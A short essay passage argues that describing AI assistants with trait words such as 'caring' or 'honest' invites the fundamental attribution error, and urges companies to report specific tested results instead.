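Trait words can mislead users even if every test result is accurate. PhilArchive's abstract of Harman's 1999 paper describes the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of explaining behaviour by a person's character and overlooking the situation. A user who has had ten pleasant conversations with an assistant may make the same mistake and trust it with a very different kind of question. This mistake is easier to make because a product can keep its name when an update changes the model behind it.

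Trait words also suggest motives. A company that calls its assistant "caring" may mean that its replies scored well for warmth, but a lonely user may think the assistant would put their interests ahead of keeping them in the conversation. A company that hasn't tested this should say only that the replies are warm. "Gave accurate answers in 97% of billing enquiries" is less appealing than "honest", but it lets customers see that the model hasn't been tested on medical advice.
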